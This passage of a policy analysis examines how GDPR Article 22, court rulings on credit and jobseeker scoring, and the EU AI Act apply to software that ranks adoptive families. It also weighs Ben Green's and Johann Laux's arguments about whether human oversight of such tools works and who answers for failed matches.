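European data protection law offers a way to challenge a decision in which human involvement is only nominal. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

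Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, an agency cannot avoid the rule on decisions made "solely" by software by having a caseworker approve whatever the software suggests. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker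 and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

A company that sells match scores is in a similar position to SCHUFA, and a caseworker who relies on them is like the lender. The comparison works best for families near the bottom of the list, because if caseworkers never contact anyone with a low score, the score alone has excluded those families. The comparison is weaker for the family at the top, because the caseworker reads the home study, makes calls and may still say no.

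A low-ranked family would also have to show that the ranking affected it significantly. Missing out on one child probably wouldn't be enough, since the family could still adopt another. Going several years without a call would make a stronger case. A child who stays in care because the software ranked a good family too low has clearly been significantly affected, but would find that very hard to prove. The GDPR's preamble also says that decisions of this kind should not concern a child, though a preamble is not binding in itself.

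Austrian courts have considered a system closer to social work. The country's employment service planned to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups, which would affect the help they got, though advisers could change the result. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but a court lifted the ban later that year because advisers had the final say. In December 2023, shortly after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. It held that the advisers' final say was not enough to decide the case, and sent it back for the lower court to examine how far the score determined what advisers did.

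If other courts follow this approach, how they measure a score's influence will matter a great deal. The random swap described in the previous section would be much better evidence than an agreement rate. An agency could use a small effect in its defense, but a large effect would help the other side, so the agency's lawyers might prefer not to run the test.

A family can also ask for an explanation. In February 2025, in another Austrian case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to a clear explanation of how their data led to an automated result. A company that claims a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh its interest against the person's. If a European agency used a proprietary formula like Family-Match's, the ruling could help families find out how it produced their result, though they will only think to ask if they suspect a problem.

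### The AI Act requires the power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the Act calls "automation bias", and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

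A caseworker who followed the list every time would not necessarily break these rules, which require that she be able to override the software but don't require her ever to do it. A training session on automation bias might satisfy the duty to make her aware of it, although being aware of the bias doesn't mean she will avoid it. An agency that gave her dozens of cases and ten minutes for each list would struggle to show that it had given her enough support.

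It is also unclear whether matching software counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention adoption or foster care. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. A foster home is arguably such a service, but matching software helps decide who will provide the home, not whether a child is entitled to one. Another entry covers the recruitment of workers and might apply where agencies employ professional foster parents.

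Some matching tools may not count as AI under the EU AI Act, whose preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act would probably not cover Pennsylvania's spreadsheet, because managers chose its weights, but its definition of AI would probably include a tool that learned its weights from past placements. The spreadsheet can mislead a caseworker as badly as a tool of that kind. The GDPR covers both, regardless of how the weights were set.

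The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Article 14 doesn't yet bind any matching tool, even one that qualifies as high-risk.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. For his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others stress that staff may depart from its advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

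His first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He cites experiments in which people failed to recognize bad advice, followed it too often or overrode good advice in biased ways. His second objection is that officials who wrongly believe a human will catch the mistakes may approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the person who was supposed to be watching.

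Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the tool is suitable for the decision and that the planned human oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence and decide whether to allow the tool.

The studies in earlier sections support part of Green's argument. Most recruiters, bail judges and participants in laboratory experiments were poor at telling good advice from bad. But Allegheny County's hotline workers screened in many families whose scores were wrongly low, and in Colorado, children seem to have done better when teams could see a risk score. Green's first objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it applies more to a ranked list, where a caseworker may never see the families the software ranked wrongly.

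A second reply is that a human decision has value even when it isn't more accurate. A family can explain to a caseworker why it withdrew from an earlier match, a child can tell her what he wants, and a court can ask her for reasons. These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but they don't justify telling the public that the person will catch the software's errors.

If an agency drops its ranked list, caseworkers will go back to email announcements, personal contacts and rules of thumb, which have their own errors and biases. A matching tool with good evidence behind it could pass the test Green proposes, but small agencies may lack the staff and data to produce that evidence. They might have to wait for a state exchange or a federal hub to do it, and children would wait in the meantime.

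In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence that people are unreliable overseers but draws a less drastic conclusion. He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by limiting their terms, having them decide in groups and letting others check their work. He also distinguishes people who help make a decision from those who correct it afterward. A caseworker choosing whom to call helps make the decision, while Florida's committee corrects only the decisions that reach it.

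Green's test would be useful for the new federal hubs. Before a hub extends its tool to more agencies, ACF could ask for evidence that caseworkers notice serious errors in the list, including when good families are ranked near the bottom. The published terms require only that human oversight exist.

### Who answers for a failed match

Suppose the software ranks a family first because the family's form is four years old. The caseworker calls the family, a committee approves the match, a judge finalizes the adoption, and a year later it breaks down. Everyone involved can blame someone else. The software company can say it only made a suggestion, and the committee can say it saw only one family.

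American courts would rarely hold the caseworker liable just for following the list. Children in state custody can sue officials for violating their constitutional rights, but federal appeals courts generally require proof that the officials knew of a serious danger and ignored it. Adoptive parents have sometimes won damages for "wrongful adoption". In 1986, the Ohio Supreme Court upheld an award against a county agency that had told a couple a baby was healthy and lied about his background. These claims concern what the agency told the parents, so they might cover a child's history that the agency concealed, but not a badly calculated rank.

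New European Union product liability rules allow claims for physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm caused by software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A child harmed in a bad placement would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, even though a caseworker had investigated the family between the ranking and the placement.

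None of these claims helps a family that nobody called or a child who never learns that the family existed, so an agency can't rely on lawsuits to expose the errors that investigations miss.

A rule that requires a human decision shouldn't leave the caseworker to take all the blame. She can reasonably answer for what she learned from the home study and the interviews, and for a warning she ignored, but not for a proprietary formula or for families that a filter removed before she opened the list. The agency should answer for the order of the list, because it chose the tool and only it can save the lists, check the lower ranks and demand corrections from the vendor.

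How an agency responds to failed matches will also affect how caseworkers use the list. If a supervisor asks for an explanation only when an override goes wrong, caseworkers will learn that the top family is the safe choice. The supervisor could instead ask after every failed match what the caseworker could have found out before deciding.
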